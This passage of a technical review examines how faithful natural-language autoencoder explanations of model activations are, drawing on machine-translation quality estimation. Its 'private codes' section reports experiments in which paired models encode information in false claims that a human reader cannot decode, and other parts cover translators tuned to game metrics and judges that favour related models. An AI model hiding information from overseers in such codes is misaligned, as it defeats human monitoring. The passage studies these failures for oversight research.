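The invented explanation of the greyhound passage can serve as an example: "A short sports report about dogs. It describes a whippet race in Leeds." Suppose the floor is 0.20 and the reconstruction has a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the activation. The normalized score is then $(0.84 - 0.20)/0.80 = 0.80$. With $\tau = 0.05$, three flips might give these results:

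| Flip | True of the input before the flip? | New cosine | New $\tilde{r}$ | Drop | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sports" to "crime" | Yes | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.15 | Yes |
| "whippet" to "terrier" | No | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.10 | Yes |
| "Leeds" to "Bristol" | No | 0.836 | 0.795 | 0.005 | No |

Grounding and truth are therefore separate properties. "Whippet" is false of the input, but removing it makes the reconstruction worse, perhaps because whippets resemble greyhounds more than terriers do. "Leeds" is also false, but removing it makes almost no difference, so training puts little pressure on the verbalizer to drop it unless other words in its place would improve the reconstruction.

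Dingeto applied the test to a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Its explanations of web texts had a high normalized reconstruction score of 0.84, but only 2.1 percent of the 1,517 specific claims tested were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The share was also low at thresholds of 0.02 (4.2 percent) and 0.10 (1.6 percent).

These figures are lower bounds, because the test misses much of what the reconstruction depends on. In a control where the activation was known to encode a particular topic, scoring by reconstruction recovered the topic only 28 percent of the time. If the test were equally sensitive to specific claims, the corrected figure would be about $2.1 / 0.28 = 7.5$ percent. It may well be less sensitive to specific claims than to topics, which would make the corrected figure higher, but most claims could be grounded only if the test missed nearly all the grounded ones. Repetition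 could also hide some grounding, because if an explanation mentions dogs twice, flipping one mention leaves the other for the reconstructor to use.

Poor edits also distort the results, but in the opposite direction. The first language model that Dingeto used to flip claims made a valid edit only 68 percent of the time. It often rewrote the surrounding text as well, which made about seven times as many claims look grounded. Dingeto used a different editor for the reported figures, and its edits were valid 99 percent of the time.

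Dingeto found that paraphrasing the explanation left 89 percent of the reconstruction score, masking only function words such as "the" and "of" left 85 percent, and masking the content words left 4 percent. So the score depends on the content words taken together, which convey the gist, but rarely on any one detail.

Part of the problem may be that the activation contains few of the details the verbalizer describes. Dingeto trained linear probes to recover information about the input from a single activation. Corrected for guessing, the probes' accuracy was about 18 percent for the gist and 6 percent for specific facts. But linear probes could miss information that is stored nonlinearly.

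Dingeto also tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims. The reward went up, but the flip test showed no more grounded claims than before. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange sentences in ways that raised its score.

### True accounts and close rivals

Denamganaï tested the same weakness with competing explanations. Training teaches the reconstructor to match one activation but doesn't require the explanation to rule out a false account of it. Denamganaï therefore predicted that explanations would be good for *identification* (telling one activation from another) but poor for *discrimination* (telling a true account of an activation from a false one).

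The experiments used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and activations from 40 real conversations. The reconstructor acted as the judge by turning each competing account into a vector, and the account whose vector was closer to the real activation won. This setup favours the NLA because the judge, unlike a human overseer, can compare accounts with the real activation and was trained alongside the verbalizer.

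The identification test compared each explanation with explanations of eight other activations. The right one won all 320 comparisons. The discrimination test compared each explanation with copies in which another language model had changed a single claim to something absent from the conversation. A second check excluded copies whose meaning had not really changed, which left 35 conversations. The original won 60.2 percent of these comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. The 95 percent interval, 47 to 73 percent, includes the 50 percent expected from guessing.

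When Denamganaï used the altered explanations to pick out the right activation from all 40, the choice was still correct 94.9 percent of the time, compared with 95.0 percent for the originals. In one conversation, the original explanation described the user's business as trademark compliance, and the altered version changed "trademark" to "copyright" but left eight other claims unchanged. Both versions identify the right conversation, but an overseer who read the altered one would be wrong about what the user wanted.

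Small changes to an explanation barely affect the reconstructor's error. Its vector was usually about 22 degrees away from the real activation, and changing one token moved the vector by only 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. Similarly, someone who is 22 kilometres from a town and walks 1.6 kilometres at right angles to the direct route ends up only about 60 metres farther away. The false rivals increased the reconstructor's error by an average of only 0.06 degrees, while substituting an explanation of another activation increased it by almost 24 degrees.

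A light rewording that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much as a false claim did. A true explanation can therefore score lower than a false one if its wording is less familiar.

The results show some sign of a preference for truth. Denamganaï also compared the originals with versions in which one word had been swapped mechanically, which did not necessarily make any claim false. The originals beat these versions 48 to 51 percent of the time, depending on how the swaps were made, which is no better than chance. The originals did better against the false rivals, the opposite of what Denamganaï had predicted, but the intervals overlap.

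A bigger problem is that the experiment relies on the verbalizer's original explanation being true, as Denamganaï acknowledges. Explanations from verbalizers for small models contain many false claims. If the claim changed in the rival was already false, both versions were false, and there was no reason to expect the reconstructor to favor the original. False claims in the originals could therefore explain some of the shortfall from 100 percent. The result is better evidence that changing a single claim barely affects the score than of how well the reconstructor detects truth.

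### Private codes

Most of the false claims may just not lower the score, but they might also raise it, which would be more serious. The verbalizer and reconstructor learn together, so they could come to use a false phrase to signal something it does not mean in English. Such a *private code* would improve the reconstruction while misleading any human reader.

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes a well-known precedent in image processing. It studies a system that learns to convert between aerial photographs and street maps. The system is trained to produce maps and photographs that look real, and to reproduce the original photograph after converting it to a map and back.

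The second goal should be impossible to meet exactly, because a map leaves out most of what a photograph shows. Many photographs with different trees and roof colours correspond to the same map. Yet the returned photographs were nearly identical to the originals. In one case, the system restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof, though the intermediate map showed the roof as solid grey.

The system had hidden the missing details in the map as variations in brightness too faint for a person to see. Chu and colleagues revealed them by increasing the contrast. They also found that they could ruin the returned photograph by adding random noise of about 1 percent of the brightness range to the map, or by saving the map as a JPEG, a common format that discards fine detail. The map looked right to a person, but the round trip was nearly perfect because of the hidden variations.

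An NLA is similarly rewarded for accurate reconstruction and penalized when its text strays from English. Choices of word, order and layout in that text could serve the same purpose as faint variations in brightness.

A code should be harder to learn in an NLA, though. In Chu and colleagues' system, training can work backward from the error in the returned photograph to calculate how each pixel of the map should change, but this calculation isn't possible for the words of an explanation.

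#### Little sign of codes in real NLAs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by shuffling the order of the explanations' paragraphs, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French, while trying to preserve its meaning. If the reconstructor relied on a code in the wording, these changes should make FVE fall sharply. All three caused only small drops, which did not grow during training.

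Two other changes, rewriting the explanation to make it coherent and condensing it to two or three sentences, each reduced FVE substantially, possibly by more as training went on. Both changes remove information, so these results are not clear evidence of a code. The coherent version, for example, leaves out claims that contradict each other. But at most one of two contradictory claims can be true, so the drop in FVE after that rewrite may mean that the reconstructor was using some false claims.

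Denamganaï's rewrite test gave a similar result on the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model that had not trained with the pair rewrote 60 explanations without changing their claims. Denamganaï measured the damage as a fraction of the distance to an explanation of a different activation. The median rewrite did 2.1 percent damage, while shuffling the words did 15.2 percent. Denamganaï concludes that any convention the pair shares lies in word order rather than word choice, although shuffling also destroys much of a sentence's ordinary meaning.

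The rewriting model and the NLA both derive from Qwen2.5-7B and could share tendencies that confound the test. About 5 percent of the rewrites did more than 25 percent damage, and a reader can't tell why from their text. Even so, neither study found that the score depended heavily on peculiar wording. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough further training would likely produce codes.

#### Codes in every synthetic run

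Dingeto found codes using stories whose exact contents were known. Each story followed a template with five blanks: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto trained a small language model on 120,000 such stories, then trained an NLA on the model's activations. The activations came from a point after the name, place and object appeared but before the activity and ending, so they could not contain the activity or ending.

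One story was about Mia, who was in a forest with a compass and would later juggle and find a bead. The NLA wrote that Mia was at the market with a mirror, then went on to paint and found a shell. This explanation had a normalized score of 0.94. Flipping each of its claims gave these results:

| Claim | True? | Drop in $\tilde{r}$ when flipped | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 | No |
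| Market | No | 0.10 | Yes |
| Mirror | No | 0.11 | Yes |
| Paint | No | 0.14 | Yes |
| Shell | No | 0.00 | No |

The reconstruction depends on three false claims and hardly at all on the one true claim. "Paint" is the clearest case. The activity had not yet appeared in the story, so no word in that position could describe what the activation contained about it. The pair used the position to send other information.

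A false but grounded claim can help reconstruction through its ordinary meaning rather than through a code. "Whippet" might help recover a greyhound activation just because the two words have similar meanings, and any competent reconstructor would then benefit from it. To rule this out, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one trained independently, without access to the pair's explanations. The new reconstructor should be unable to use a false claim that works only through a convention between the original two models.

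In the positions that appeared to carry codes, 53 to 89 percent of claims were grounded with the original reconstructor, compared with 8 to 23 percent with the new one. True claims that had been grounded stayed grounded, so the drop was not simply due to the new reconstructor being less accurate. Dingeto found codes in all five runs of the standard training method, three on the stories and two on a second set of texts about a marketplace.

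#### How both findings can hold

The two sets of results come from very different systems. The Claude NLAs start from large language models trained on an enormous amount of English, so the reconstructor already associates "market" with markets. Dingeto's language model was trained only on stories built from a template, with between 8 and 20 possible words for each blank. A pair with such a small vocabulary and so little prior knowledge can more easily give "market" a new meaning.

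The tests also detect different kinds of code. If a pair used "contest" instead of "race" to signal greyhounds, a paraphrase might change "contest" back to "race" and remove the signal. But if the pair used "whippet" to signal greyhounds, a faithful paraphrase or French translation would still mention a whippet, because both preserve what the explanation claims. The code would survive, so the FVE would barely change.

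Dingeto's codes are of this second kind. They consist of false claims, such as a market in place of a forest. An independent reconstructor that had learned different sentence patterns gave nearly the same results. The paraphrase tests are therefore good evidence that real NLAs do not rely much on codes in their wording, but little evidence about codes in their claims. Detecting codes in the claims requires an independent reconstructor or a way of checking the claims.

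Another of Dingeto's experiments suggests that the problem may also occur outside artificial stories. An NLA for Pythia-160M, a very small model trained on ordinary text, named words that supposedly occurred in the input. Of these, 48 percent were grounded but only 6 percent were true. The experiment had no independent reconstructor, so this result could reflect either a code or near misses such as "whippet". Dingeto's proposed remedy, RECAP, trains the target model to keep chosen information easy to read and leaves the verbalizer unchanged.

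### Old and new failures of the round trip

Machine translation has several of the same problems. Its *cancelling errors* most closely resemble private codes. These errors usually arise by accident in translation, but an NLA's training rewards them because it changes both the verbalizer and the reconstructor in whatever way improves the round trip. Replacing the back-translator partly fixes the problem in translation, and replacing the reconstructor works the same way for an NLA.

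An explanation can also copy in a milder way, by quoting the last words of the input. This helps the reconstructor a great deal. The quotation is readable and true, but a reader who has the input text doesn't need it, and it can raise the score of an explanation whose other claims are false.

*Paraphrase* can still affect the score, even though the test compares vectors, because the reconstructor works better on some styles of text than others. Dingeto gave the reconstructor the original input text instead of an explanation. The normalized score was 0.27, compared with 0.84 for the explanation, even though no explanation could be more accurate about the input. Dingeto attributes part of the difference to the reconstructor's training on text in the style of explanations. Low scores are therefore as hard to interpret as in back-translation, where either the forward or the back translation could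 be at fault.

The most important new failure is that the round trip no longer exposes invented details. If a translator adds "in Leeds" to a sentence about a greyhound race, a competent back-translator will translate the phrase back into English, and a tester who compares the two English texts will see it. A reconstructor, however, can ignore the phrase and still produce a good vector.

Errors that do affect the reconstruction are also harder to find than in translation, where a tester who gets back "whippet" instead of "greyhound" can see which word is wrong. With an NLA, the same mistake only slightly changes the distance between two vectors, which already includes a much larger error. To find the faulty claim, a tester has to change the claims one at a time, and Denamganaï's results suggest that even then the difference may be too small to show which claim is wrong.

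## Quality estimation in machine translation

*Quality estimation* (QE) compares a translation directly with its source, whereas a round trip examines only the back-translation. A QE metric is a function $f(s, t)$ that takes a source text $s$ and a translation $t$ and returns a score, a list of errors, or both, without using a reference translation. Moon and colleagues explain that QE originally meant predicting how much editing a translation would need. It now usually means scoring the quality itself, and round-trip scores were an early way of doing this.

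*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the task with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian"), which a system translates as "I don't speak Spanish!" The English is fluent, but it changes "we" to "I" and Italian to Spanish. In the example, a metric scores the translation 25 out of 100.

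### Regression models and prompted models

Most QE metrics follow one of two designs. In a regression model, a network that can process both languages learns to predict the scores that people gave to past translations. If $h_i$ is the human score for the $i$-th translation, training typically reduces

$$\sum_i \big(f(s_i, t_i) - h_i\big)^2$$

CometKiwi, a widely used metric from 2022, adapts a multilingual language model in this way. It is trained mostly on *direct assessments*, in which a rater scores a whole translation from 0 to 100.

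MetricX-25, Google's more recent metric, starts from Gemma 3, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. It is trained first on direct assessments, rescaled to make scores from strict and lenient raters comparable, and then on a mix of direct assessments and MQM scores. A label in the input specifies which kind of score to predict. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues pair the metric with a second model that marks the location, severity and category of each error.

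The other design needs no training on ratings. GEMBA-MQM prompts a general-purpose language model to list a translation's errors with their MQM categories and severities, and a formula turns the list into a score. Because the model can produce a different list each time, the second version of GEMBA-MQM averages ten runs. *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, 2026) shows that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters can evaluate translations in a single run. These models also suggest corrections, and they rank translation systems better than older neural metrics do. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a prompted judge that checks accuracy and fluency in separate passes.

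For its 2026 campaign, WMT26 (2026) set this formula for converting marked errors into a score:

$$\text{score} = \max(0,\; 100 - 10\,n_{\text{major}} - 2.5\,n_{\text{minor}})$$

With two major errors, "I don't speak Spanish!" would score 80, far above the 25 in the illustration. A fixed penalty per error is lenient on short texts, where two errors can ruin the whole message. The rules reduce this leniency slightly by giving zero to any translation covered entirely by a single major error. Omissions need a separate field because missing content has no location in the translation.

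### How researchers judge a metric

For most languages, WMT now tests metrics against human ratings collected through *error span annotation* (ESA). A rater marks the errors and their severity, then gives the translation a score from 0 to 100. Unlike in MQM, the rater doesn't sort the errors into categories.

WMT measures separately how well a metric ranks whole systems and how well it judges single segments. For systems, *pairwise accuracy* is the share of system pairs that the metric puts in the same order as the human raters. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) explains that it replaced ordinary correlation, which a few unusually bad systems can dominate. But pairwise accuracy treats a near tie and a clear win alike. WMT therefore switched to *soft pairwise accuracy*:

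$$\text{SPA} = \text{average over pairs of } \big(1 - |p^{\text{human}} - p^{\text{metric}}|\big)$$

Each $p$ is a p-value from a statistical test of whether one system is better than the other. It is near 0 if the scores clearly favour the first system, near 1 if they clearly favour the second, and near 0.5 if they don't separate the two. Suppose $p$ is 0.02 for the human ratings and 0.40 for the metric. Both favour the first system, so pairwise accuracy gives full credit, but SPA gives 0.62 because the metric's scores separate the systems much less clearly than the human ratings do.

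For segments, WMT25 took pairs of translations of the same source text and counted how often the metric's scores matched human judgments of which was better or whether they tied. WMT26 used a measure proposed in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025), which correlates the difference between two translations' human scores with the difference between their metric scores over many pairs. Comparing translations of the same source prevents a metric from doing well just by predicting which source texts are difficult.

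### Results in 2025 and 2026

The table gives some results from the two campaigns. The 2025 figures cover 14 language pairs. The 2026 figures cover eight and come from the Tencent Hunyuan Team's *Hy-MT3* (2026), which reproduces part of WMT26's official results. The segment columns use different measures in the two years, so they can't be compared.

| Metric | Uses a reference? | Systems, 2025 | Segments, 2025 | Systems, 2026 | Segments, 2026 |
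|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model (GPT-4.1 in 2025, Gemini 3.6 Flash in 2026) | No | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| chrF, which counts shared character sequences | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET-22, a regression model | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| CometKiwi, a regression model | No | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |

In 2025, prompted language models were the best at ranking translation systems, but they were worse at judging single segments than simple measures of overlap with a human reference. Lavie and colleagues found this surprising and could not fully explain it, though they note that the source texts were longer and harder than in earlier years and covered more languages.

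By 2026, prompted models without references led at both levels. The models had improved, but the references had also become less useful. In 2025, professional translators wrote the references from scratch, whereas WMT26 announced that its references would be machine translations corrected by people or selected by software. The comparison therefore doesn't show that QE would beat a metric with a good human reference. Large commercial models may not be essential, since the official findings paper, listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, is subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

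### Small changes of meaning

Researchers use *challenge sets* to test whether metrics detect specific errors, such as one wrong number in an otherwise excellent translation. According to *FiRE* (2026), an annotator or a script usually inserts a particular kind of error into a correct translation. The metric passes if it scores the original above the damaged copy.

The best-known collection is ACES, which Chantal Amrhein, Nikita Moghe and Liane Guillou published in 2022. It has 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs and covers 68 kinds of error, including wrong numbers and wrong names. For each kind, a metric's score is

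$$\tau = \frac{\text{passes} - \text{failures}}{\text{passes} + \text{failures}}$$

A metric that passes 80 of 100 examples scores 0.6, and random guessing scores about 0. No metric did best on every kind of error. Amrhein and colleagues recommended combining metrics with different strengths and designing metrics that give more weight to the source.

Inserted errors show what a metric can miss, but not how much it misses in real translations. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* gives some idea of that amount. In that study, WMT's standard annotations covered only 21 percent of the errors that highly skilled translators found, while two automatic tools, GEMBA-MQM and the fine-tuned model xCOMET, covered 33 to 44 percent. Coverage doesn't measure false alarms, however, and Lavie and colleagues report that finding errors without marking too much correct text remains difficult.

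### Fluent translations with the wrong meaning

A metric that ignored the source could still do fairly well, because clumsily worded translations often have the wrong meaning too. WMT25 included a baseline, Sentinel-cand, to test how well such a metric would do. This regression model scores a translation without using the source or a reference, so it cannot measure whether the translation is accurate.

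| Metric | What it reads | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-cand | Translation only | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi | Source and translation | 0.526 | 0.484 |

CometKiwi scored lower than Sentinel-cand, whose only input is the translation, at both the system and segment levels. CometKiwi may still use the source, but access to it gave no visible advantage. On the two language pairs without references, Sentinel-cand also ranked systems slightly better than MetricX-25 (0.593 to 0.583), though MetricX-25 was better on segments.

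The cause is probably the training data, where adequacy and fluency are so closely correlated that a regression model can predict human scores fairly well from fluency alone. The model then overrates fluent translations that don't match the source. In their summary of WMT25's challenge sets, Lavie and colleagues list high scores for fluent but irrelevant text among the metrics' major weaknesses.

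### Preference for related models

Daniel Deutsch, Rotem Dror and Dan Roth made a more general objection in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (2022). Any QE metric implicitly defines a translator, the one that always outputs the text with the highest score:

$$t^*(s) = \arg\max_t f(s, t)$$

Scoring a system with $f$ therefore amounts to using one translation model to evaluate another. The metric gives higher scores to systems that resemble its own implicit translator, and it can give a better translation, even a human one, a lower score for being different. A reference helps because it adds information from outside the metric. Deutsch and colleagues concluded that reference-free metrics are useful for diagnosing a system's behaviour but should not be used to measure progress.

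The argument applies most directly when a language model judges its own work. The main metric in *Hy-MT3*, TransRubric, averages the scores of two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in its reasoning mode was the best translator by this metric, averaging 94.1, two points ahead of the next model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came fourth when GPT-OSS-120B judged the same benchmarks with a GEMBA prompt.

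Either self-preference or real improvements that TransRubric detected and the other judge did not would explain this pattern. The newer Qwen model in the comparison ranked fifth by both metrics, so it got no similar advantage. Both judges also had reference translations on these benchmarks, which should have reduced any bias.

Using judges from several companies is a common precaution. Burkert and colleagues used three and measured how much each favoured its own company's models.

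### Unfamiliar languages and texts

CometKiwi was one of the best reference-free metrics in 2022. At WMT25, which included short stories, social media posts and speech transcripts in 16 language pairs, it ranked only 51.5 percent of system pairs correctly, barely better than chance. GPT-4.1 ranked 84.9 percent correctly. CometKiwi was trained mainly on WMT ratings from 2017 to 2019. The WMT25 test differed from that training data in several ways, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered most.

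The performance of QE metrics already varied widely between languages in 2019. The best metric that teams submitted that year had a correlation with human judgments of systems of 0.936 for English to German but 0.118 for English to Chinese, according to figures that Moon and colleagues reproduce. Even a metric that works within each language can mislead when researchers average its scores over several. *XQ-MEval* (2026) describes a set of translations built to have equal quality in different languages. Nine metrics gave them unequal scores, and such differences can move a multilingual system up or down a ranking for reasons unrelated to its quality. The paper proposes rescaling each language's scores before averaging them.

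Some outputs are unlike anything in the training data. Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) built a challenge set that includes empty translations and text in the wrong language. A person can easily judge such cases, but Lavie and colleagues found that metrics' scores for low-quality and unusual outputs were unstable.

### Optimising a translator against the metric

Developers also use metrics to improve their systems, in three main ways:

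- **Reranking.** The system writes several candidate translations, and a QE metric picks the one to output.
- **Minimum Bayes risk decoding.** The system again writes several candidates, $t_1$ to $t_n$. A reference-based metric $u$ then compares each candidate with all the others, as if they were references, and the system outputs the one with the highest average score, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j u(t, t_j)$.
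- **Reinforcement learning.** Training rewards the system for translations that the metric scores highly, so it needs no selection step afterwards.

All three raise the metric's score faster than the quality that people perceive. A simple model of reranking shows why. Measure both metric scores and human ratings in standard deviations, and let $r$ be the correlation between them among a system's candidates. If both follow bell curves and $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws, choosing the highest-scoring candidate gives

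$$\text{gain in score} = m_n, \qquad \text{gain in human rating} = r \, m_n$$

With ten candidates $m_n$ is 1.54, and with a hundred it is 2.51. If $r$ is 0.5, the human rating rises by 0.77 and 1.25, half as much as the score. The translations do improve, but the score overstates the improvement by more as the number of candidates grows. The gap can be even larger in practice, because a wide search finds the unusual translations that the metric scores least accurately.

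For this reason, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned that its automatic ranking might favour systems that used reranking or minimum Bayes risk decoding, and said that a human ranking would replace it.

#### The effect at WMT25

Some of the translation systems in the 2025 campaign had been tuned to score well on automatic metrics. To measure how much these systems affect the metrics' reliability, Lavie and colleagues calculated each metric's agreement with human rankings (SPA) for all the systems and for a subset without the tuned ones. If tuning had inflated a metric's scores, its agreement with human rankings should rise when the tuned systems are removed.

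| Metric | Type | All systems | Without tuned systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Word overlap with a reference | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| chrF | Character overlap with a reference | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| COMET-22 | Regression, with a reference | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | Regression, with a reference | 0.727 | 0.749 |
| MetricX-25-QE | Regression, no reference | 0.681 | 0.747 |
| CometKiwi | Regression, no reference | 0.526 | 0.551 |
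| Sentinel-cand | Regression, translation only | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| GEMBA-v2 | Prompted, no reference | 0.811 | 0.819 |
| TASER-No-Ref | Prompted, no reference | 0.833 | 0.836 |

The overlap measures hardly changed, and every regression model in the table improved. The two versions of MetricX-25 are the most useful comparison because they start from the same language model. The version without a reference was clearly worse when the tuned systems were included, but the two were almost equal when those systems were left out. A reference therefore gave MetricX-25 some protection against tuning but little other advantage in ranking systems.

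Sentinel-cand gained the most, although developers have little reason to tune a system against a metric that doesn't use the source text. Tuning against one learned metric probably also raises scores on others with similar training, so testing a system with a different metric from the one used to tune it only partly solves the problem. CometKiwi gained just 0.025 and still ranked systems poorly, so tuning was not its main problem.

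Prompted models were almost unaffected, possibly because most teams in 2025 were still tuning against regression models. This may not last, because developers have begun to use prompted judges for selection too. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that translates a text, repeatedly revises its translation, and then chooses among the drafts. CometKiwi-XL, a larger version of CometKiwi, makes some of these choices. The paper also describes a language model that reads two translations and picks the more accurate one.

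#### Remedies

The surest remedy is human evaluation. WMT26 planned to have human raters evaluate every system, without first using automatic scores to discard weak ones. Human ratings can also show that optimisation has worked. *Direct Quality Optimization*, a method in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, trains a translation model to prefer outputs that a QE model scores highly, and human evaluation confirmed that the translations had improved.

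Researchers have also tried to make the metrics better at comparing translations, which selection requires. In *PEAR*, Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post trained a QE model to read two translations of the same source and predict which is better and by how much. Training also encourages the prediction to change sign when the translations are swapped, so that their order doesn't matter. PEAR outperformed models with the same training setup that scored one translation at a time.

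Software that selects translations without a human reference can still choose poor ones. For some languages at WMT26, software chose the translations to serve as references, and *In the Blind* (2026) reports how human raters scored them. From English into Chinese, the chosen translations averaged 66 out of 100, about 11 points below the average of six strong translation systems on the same segments. The gap was about the same for Korean. Across all the languages tested, the chosen translations had 1.58 marked errors per segment, compared with 1.22 for translations people wrote from scratch.

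### The supply of human judgments

Both designs depend on judgments from people who read the source and the translation. Regression models learn from these judgments. Prompted models can produce a score without them, but people need the judgments to check whether the score can be trusted. WMT collects such judgments and offers them to entrants as rankings from 2008 to 2015, direct assessments from 2016 onwards, MQM annotations from 2020 to 2024, and ESA scores from 2025.

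Individual judgments are noisy. In a test for *Hy-MT3*, ten annotators with degrees in English scored 651 translations between Chinese and English. Their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points on a 100-point scale. Ten runs of the metric TransRubric had a standard deviation of only 3.3. This shows that the metric is consistent, but it could still make the same error in every run.

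Tencent also had experts revise the annotators' scores and used the averages as the correct answers. In choosing the better of two translations, TransRubric matched these answers 59.9 percent of the time, while the annotators matched them 54.7 percent of the time on average. The test favoured the annotators, since the correct answers came partly from their scores. A metric can thus be more reliable than a typical annotator, but Tencent could show this only because it had more skilled readers of both languages to correct the annotators.

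## Checking an explanation claim by claim

Researchers first split the explanation into separate claims, because a single score for a whole paragraph can hide one false detail among many true ones. They cannot compare the claims directly with the source, as quality estimation does for a translation, because the source is a vector. Instead, they usually compare the claims with the text that the target model was reading, a comparison that a language model can make. They can also compare the claims with the output of another method for reading the activation, such as a linear probe.

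The invented explanation of the greyhound passage was "A short sports report about dogs. It describes a whippet race in Leeds." A judge might find five claims: that the text is a sports report, that it concerns dogs, that it describes a race, that the dogs are whippets, and that the race is in Leeds. The passage supports the first three, contradicts the claim that the dogs are whippets, and doesn't mention Leeds.

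### Three judges

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues divide the evaluation among three judges. All three are the same language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but each receives only the information its task requires.

| Judge | What it reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | The explanation and a question | Picks an answer from a list |
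| Support | The explanation and the source text | Labels each claim supported, contradicted or unsupported |
| Writing | The explanation | Marks defects of clarity, coherence and economy |

The support judge must quote the source for every claim it labels supported or contradicted. Its labels give two scores. *Assertion risk* is the share of claims that the source contradicts or does not support, which is 40 percent for the greyhound explanation. *Confabulated token coverage* is the share of the explanation's tokens that those claims occupy. If each word is one token and the judge marks "whippet" and "in Leeds", the coverage is 3 of 13 tokens, or 23 percent.

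Using separate judges shows how an explanation has failed. One source text gives a man's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gives three other names as his real name, including "Tracy Ellzell". The support judge marks these names as contradicted. The writing judge cannot detect that they are wrong, but marks them as inconsistent with one another. A reader would still learn from the explanation that the passage is about somebody's real name.

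The usefulness judge answers three kinds of question. It identifies properties of the source, such as its topic or tense, picks the true continuation of the text from ten candidates, and predicts whether the target model will answer a user, refuse or ask for clarification. A rough idea of the topic may be enough to answer many of these questions, so Lek and colleagues added a harder test built from pairs of similar texts.

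In their illustration, one text is "Alice lent Bob a book" and the other is "Bob lent Alice a book". The judge has to answer "Who lent the book?" for the first text, once with that text's explanation and once with the explanation of the other text, the *hard negative*. If $y$ is the right answer, the score is

$$\text{separation} = \log \frac{p(y \mid z_{\text{matched}})}{p(y \mid z_{\text{hard}})}$$

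An explanation that says only that someone lent a book scores zero, because it fits both texts equally well. If the judge gives "Alice" a probability of 0.8 with the right explanation and 0.2 with the other, the separation is $\log 4 = 1.39$ nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

Across 658 real pairs, the average separation rose from 0.6–1.1 nats after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 nats after a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. The explanations therefore became better at distinguishing texts that share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Most of the separation came from the wrong explanation misleading the judge rather than the right one helping it. This is partly because a judge that starts at 50 percent can gain at most 0.69 nats from a good explanation but can lose any amount from a misleading one.

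### Useful explanations with mostly unsupported claims

Lek and colleagues applied the judges to four NLAs that Anthropic has released for open models. All the figures are percentages.

| Target model | Source properties identified | True continuation picked | Assertion risk | Token coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 98.0 | 92.6 | 74.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7 | 96.6 | 83.1 | 67.5 |
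| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7 | 98.2 | 76.3 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 99.0 | 76.4 | 56.9 |

The explanations identify the right continuation almost every time, but three quarters to nine tenths of their claims have no support in the source. For Qwen2.5-7B, the source supports about 7 percent of the claims. Other researchers trained an ordinary NLA for the same model as a control for false descriptions and, using a different judge, found a similar share of its claims to be true, 7.6 percent.

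Both results are possible because "whippet" is wrong for the greyhound passage but would still lead a judge to pick the continuation about a dog race. A human reader can also use a wrong detail to answer a broad question correctly. But the explanation can mislead a reader who takes each of its claims as fact.

Lek and colleagues used Anthropic's method to train new NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B so they could track confabulation over training. They combined assertion risk and the number of writing defects into one index, measured relative to its value after the warm start. The index rose with FVE in all three runs (correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90).

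These correlations are less informative than they look, because any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate, and half of the index measures bad writing. Assertion risk rose by at most about 11 percentage points and ended at 78 to 84 percent for the NLAs, so at least two thirds of the claims must have been unsupported before reinforcement learning began. This modest rise is not far from the roughly flat rate of false claims that Anthropic reported for its Claude NLAs, and differences in model size and judge could explain the gap.

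### What point reconstruction cannot reward

Lek and colleagues also found a flaw in the reconstruction reward that would remain even with a perfect reconstructor. An explanation $z$ usually fits many activations, but the reconstructor has to answer with a single vector $u$. Both $u$ and the activation $H$ have length one, so the average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|H - u\|^2 \mid z\right] = 2 - 2\, u \cdot \mu(z), \qquad \mu(z) = \mathbb{E}[H \mid z]$$

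Here $\mu(z)$ is the average of all the activations that fit the explanation, weighted by how likely each one is. The error is smallest when $u$ points the same way as $\mu(z)$, and its minimum is $2 - 2\|\mu(z)\|$. The best achievable reward therefore depends only on the length of $\mu(z)$, so it can be the same for two explanations even when very different sets of activations fit them.

Their example has four equally likely activations, pointing right, left, up and down.

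| Explanation | Candidates left | Average of the candidates | Lowest average error |
|---|---|---|---|
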